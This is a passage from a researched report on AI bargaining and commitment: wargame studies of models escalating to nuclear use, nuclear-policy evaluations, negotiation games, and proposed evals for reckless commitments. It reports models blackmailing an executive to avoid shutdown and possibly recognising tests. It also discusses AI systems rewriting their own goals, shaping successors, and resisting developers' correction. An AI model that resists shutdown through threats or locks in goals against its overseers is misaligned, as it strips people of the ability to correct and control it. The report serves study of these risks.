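Changing a model's weights is harder. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* describes how researchers gave a model a new motivation by training it on invented documents about a persona called PRISM-4, then on examples of an assistant acting and reasoning as PRISM-4 would. In later tests, the model cheated on its tasks about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 100 per cent without the training on examples. An AI system that could add documents about itself to its training data might therefore not get the effect it wanted.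 In this experiment, people chose the motivation and the training data.

A system might also shape its successors. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that an advanced system might, for example, commit itself by training a successor to follow a particular decision rule, or add a surrogate goal through fine-tuning (further training).

| What changes | Evidence so far | How it could be reversed |
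|---|---|---|
| Notes and instructions | Agents with lasting memory and file access have the means | Anyone who can edit the files can change them back |
| Weights, through training data | Researchers have given models new motivations | Developers can restore saved weights |
| A successor's goals | A proposal about future systems | Developers can retrain or withdraw the successor while they still control it |

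### Models in simulated crises

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues tested earlier language models in wargames between invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides publicly announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would actually do. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made a chosen action more extreme. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. The win figures below leave out the three games in which a model played itself.

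| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear threats, displays or strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear attack or threat and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

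GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when it had no deadline, and its opponents took advantage of this. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn. Gemini, its opponent, had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces. An opponent that infers an agent's disposition from its past behavior can therefore be badly wrong when circumstances change.

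Gemini described its unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, more often than the other models. It won only 4 of its 12 games against them, which fits the evidence that a reputation for madness rarely helps leaders. But the instructions had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so the strategy was not entirely Gemini's own.

Payne also argues that credible threats can speed up a war. When Claude played itself, both sides found each other highly credible, and they began using nuclear weapons on turn 4 and the game ended on turn 7. This is weak evidence, because each model played itself only once. GPT-5.2 also found its own copy highly credible, but that game lasted 40 turns and neither side used a nuclear weapon.

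The games may have encouraged aggression. They all ended with a winner, so a concession could bring a model closer to losing, and in some scenarios a side was told that its opportunity might not come again. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so other details may have contributed to the change in GPT-5.2. The results suggest that these models often escalate when threatened, but do not show how often the models would do so in a dispute where both sides could gain by settling.

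### Dispositions that change with the question

Jensen and colleagues tested how stable such tendencies are with 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varying which country the model was advising and how the scenario described the danger. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7. Most of those GLM-4.7 answers recommended threats.

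The researchers asked each question five times, shuffling the answer options. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models were more likely to recommend a nuclear threat or strike when added sentences said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option.

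These models were choosing from a list of answers and faced no opponent, so the study does not show how they would act in a real crisis. But it suggests that an opponent would learn little from a single test about how a model will respond to an attack. Even many tests might mislead the opponent if they used different wording or gave the model a different role.

### Bargaining and blackmail

Models' tendencies also differ in simpler games. Payne describes an earlier study, conducted with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those who defected, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when hostile opponents exploited them. *PieArena* (2026) reports that leading models negotiate about as well as business-school students, but skill at negotiating does not show whether a model's threats are credible.

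Models have also made threats when facing shutdown. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, which develops Claude, models discovered an executive's indiscretion and learned that they would be shut down. The scenario made other ways of objecting seem useless. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of tests, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Newer models have done this much less often in similar tests, but some may have recognised that they were being tested.

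Anthropic has since stressed the need to distinguish a model that makes an ordinary mistake from one that knowingly acts against its operator's wishes. It treats a model's written reasoning with caution because that reasoning may not reflect what led to the action. The same caution applies to Payne's study, which relies heavily on the models' explanations of their strategies.

None of these studies lets a model choose its own disposition and then measures whether the choice helped. Gemini tried to manage its reputation but did not rewrite the goals or instructions it would follow later. Researchers could test this directly in the challenger's game by letting a model edit the instructions for its later moves and telling it how likely the challenger is to see the edit. A realistic agent would become vengeful only if that probability was above 40 per cent, while an ignorant one would do so at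 any probability above zero.

### Testing for reckless commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing tests for a related weakness, binding oneself too early. In its 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni proposes checking whether models recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, including when a user asks for one. Other tests would check whether models understand these improvements, whether they are overconfident about unsettled questions, and whether they look for relevant information before high-stakes decisions.

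The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. Later tests could use more realistic settings, including Payne's crisis simulation. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations. He is also unsure how well results from current models will apply to future ones.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make such commitments (*Summer Update 2026*). DiGiovanni's *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out the next steps and what he would count as a clear failure. In the agenda, he says that current models have mostly reasoned poorly about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), even when given a lot of background, but he describes this as anecdotal.

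### How AI changes the earlier results

AI systems are easier to copy and inspect than people, which could make conflict less or more likely. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) compares dangerous commitments to a driver throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. Close monitoring might catch the driver before he does it, but he also has more reason to do it if the other driver can see him.

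Software can also change much faster than a person's character. An agent can therefore tailor its disposition to each opponent more easily, but opponents have less reason to expect that disposition to last. Fast changes are dangerous when others can't verify them quickly. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

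Some operators may want a system that nobody can restrain. Payne cites research by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. This would be delegation, with the government choosing the machine's disposition.

Developers can also forbid an AI system to change its own goals, which would keep it from making itself vengeful or stubborn. DiGiovanni warns that a strict ban could backfire. If a war killed everyone able to approve a change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal to protect what it cares about from threats. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans. But the system would then have to judge for itself whether it could reach anyone and whether the new goal was a surrogate.

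Developers who can reverse an edit may not need to prevent it. In the challenger's game, the threat of revenge no longer deters a challenger who thinks there is more than a 4/7 chance that the developers will remove the system's motive for revenge after an attack but before the system retaliates. A realistic system that expected this would have no reason to become vengeful.

An AI system that had edited its own goals would have a reason to stop its developers from reversing the edit. Everitt and colleagues warn that even an unmodified realistic agent will resist attempts to correct its goals, because it judges the correction by the goals it already has. A system that relied on a desire for revenge to deter attacks would have another reason to resist, because the desire would deter attackers only if they believed that the developers could not remove it in time.
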